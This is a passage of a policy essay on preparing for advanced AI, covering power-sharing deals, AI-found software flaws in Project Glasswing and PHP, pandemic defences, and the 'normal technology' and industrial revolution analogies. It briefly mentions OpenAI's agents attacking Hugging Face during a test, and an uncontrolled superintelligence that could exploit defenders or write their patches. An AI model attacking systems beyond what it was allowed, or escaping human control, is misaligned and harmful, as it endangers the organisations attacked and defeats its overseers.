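Some agreements are also possible only while nobody knows who will win the race. For example, the United States and China could each promise to share power and wealth if they get superintelligence first. Suppose a country values resources by their square root, so that each extra unit matters less than the last. A guaranteed 20% of the world's resources is then worth 0.45 to it, while a 20% chance of having everything is worth 0.2. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse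 concede that making the promise credible would be very hard.

They would also decide now what an AI should do if a president gave it an unconstitutional order, spread data centres among democratic countries, and let civil servants use the best models. They want early work on who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems should have if they might be conscious. Early rules may turn out to be wrong, so some could be temporary or apply only once an intelligence explosion had begun. One possible trigger is AI doing half the labour of machine-learning research, though it would be hard to tell when that had happened.

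AI could help people prepare. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to build tools that forecast events, check arguments and advise officials. They cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But a dishonest government could also use AI's persuasiveness to spread falsehoods.

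AI can speed up safety research too, but only the thinking and computing. Suppose a new generation of models takes 180 days to build, and making it safe takes 90 days of research and 30 days of watching it work with real users. If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the next generation arrives after 18 days. The safety research now takes 9 days, but watching the model still takes 30. Faster safety research therefore doesn't remove the need for a waiting period.

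### Can defenders fix software fast enough?

Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, the largest test so far of whether defenders can use a head start. Anthropic (2026) publishes figures for the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use.

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
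| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

About 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. In eight weeks, the ledger gained 15 fixes while Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. Even by Anthropic's own count, maintainers have fixed only 12% of what it reported to them.

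The reports vary in quality. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, examined 34 reports and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). According to VulnCheck, attackers have exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. Most may have been minor, or maintainers may have fixed the serious ones in time. The figures also leave out repairs that companies in Glasswing made to their own products. But they show that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step. People still have to check each report, write a repair that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it.

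A flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, is an example of the same problem. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) says that a developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to exploit it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the security team could not agree on one. The foundation calls the delay in fixing the flaw "a structural failure".

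On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack that let an outsider run code on a server. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), Calif's researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the repair changed about 200 files. The affected software's developers told large web hosts in advance and kept the details secret until the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked the day before the public release on 21 October. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. Many organisations took their websites offline as a precaution.

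The defenders mostly succeeded in that case. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the expected wave of mass break-ins did not come. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But Amazon detected some attacks before the public release, so a few skilled attackers had either found the flaws themselves or stolen the details. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins can't settle that, because the precautions may have prevented them.

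The next round went less well. Two days after the October release, someone published another flaw that let attackers run code, and nearly four weeks later PHP was still preparing a fix (Arghire, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, 2026). On 19 November PHP released fixes for seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

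Defenders need people and money at least as much as they need better AI. A small group of volunteers and contractors handles PHP's security reports (Daubois, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, 2026). In August Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security and began giving more defenders its strongest model's findings without access to the model (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). The credits pay for more scanning but not for maintainers' salaries.

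Better engineering can also remove whole classes of flaws. Both October flaws came from mistakes in how PHP manages memory, and newer programming languages such as Rust largely prevent such mistakes. Rewriting old software takes years, so essential services also need a way to work without that software. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Engineers restored it within hours because they could still operate the switches by hand.

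### Preparing for an engineered pandemic

Defenders have less time to respond to biological threats than to software threats. Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Governments hope to shorten the process to 100 days. If 100 people carried a new disease and infections doubled every four days, they would double 25 times in that period, nominally reaching 3.4 billion. The real number would be lower because people would start avoiding one another, but a vaccine would still come too late for many of them.

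Physical barriers work even against diseases that nobody has identified yet. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If good masks halve transmission and cleaner indoor air halves it again, each infects 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend stockpiling advanced protective equipment, tracking new pathogens and installing far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills germs in the air but barely penetrates human skin. Fitting lamps in millions of buildings would take years, so a government worried about 2027 should buy masks first.

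Pandemic defences show why protective technology is a good investment under uncertainty. They would save lives in a natural pandemic, and they give an attacker little help. Other technologies are harder to classify. Better surveillance could catch a terrorist group but also help a dictator find opponents.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that change will be so fast. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping its control. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. The last step is slow. Hospital systems that predict sepsis often fail with real patients, and self-driving cars took far longer than expected because streets are full of unusual situations. Prospect reports that they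 therefore expect AI to take decades to transform most fields.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, societies have time to adapt and don't need to restrict who can have AI. They prefer resilience to non-proliferation, which they think would be hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. They would put the main defences where attacks arrive. A request for a model to write a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for advertising or fraud, but an email service can detect that the same sender has written to a million strangers.

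Their clearest answer to the events of 2026 dates from 2025, when Narayanan said that even recursive self-improvement would not be an exception to the usual slow adoption, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. His evidence was that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. But that share rose to about 7% within days when OpenAI began choosing the model automatically, so a company can sometimes speed up adoption just by changing a setting. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* announces a book for 2027, which may give a fuller reply.

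Slow adoption is a good reason to expect hospitals and law firms to change gradually. It limits self-improvement much less, because an AI company can use its own model the day training finishes. Hugging Face also didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to attack it. Slow adoption can even make resilience harder, because criminals can use a new model immediately, while the hospitals and small businesses they attack may take months to install a fix.

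### The industrial revolution analogy

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thinks AI is more like the industrial revolution than the atomic bomb, which was a self-contained technology with an obvious military use. In CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on AGI*, he points out that the industrial revolution was a broad process of growth and automation, not a single machine. People who share this view conclude that governments should regulate dangerous uses of AI, as they regulated factories and explosives, rather than AI itself.

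The comparison captures AI's generality, and steamboats show how regulating one use of a technology can succeed. Robert Fulton began a commercial steamboat service in 1807, and by 1848 about 230 boiler explosions on American steamboats had killed some 2,500 people. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a strong one in 1852, which required inspectors to test boilers and license engineers. Deaths from explosions then fell, without Congress having to regulate steam power as a whole.

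That success depended on having time and on accidents that the country could survive. Congress had 45 years to learn from one explosion after another. If AI compressed a century of technological change into a decade, those 45 years of change would take four and a half, less than a third of the time between Congress's first law and its second. Regulators can still learn from the limited accidents that ordinary AI products cause, but an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone before anyone could pass a better law.

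Rules on how AI is used would also miss dangers inside AI companies. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. The industrial revolution is therefore a good template for regulating AI in medicine, transport and finance, but a bad one for regulating how frontier models are trained and tested. *Analysis of key AI analogies* compares seven popular analogies and likewise finds that no precedent closely matches AI on all the features that matter for governing it.

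### What resilience does not address

Resilience is mainly a defence against misuse. It works best against attackers of limited skill who use known methods, because defenders can prepare for those. It would not stop a superintelligence that humans could not control. Such a system could keep looking for whatever the defenders had overlooked, and it might also be writing their software patches. The PHP Foundation still has a person work on every patch, a sensible safeguard that defenders will be tempted to drop as bug reports pile up.

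Resilience also doesn't remove the motive for war. A country with reliable power grids and stockpiles of masks would suffer less from an attack, but its rival would still fear being permanently overtaken. Laws passed in advance can make it harder for one person or company to seize power, as long as soldiers, officials and judges can enforce them. These laws would give little protection once a government had replaced those people with AI that obeyed only its leader.
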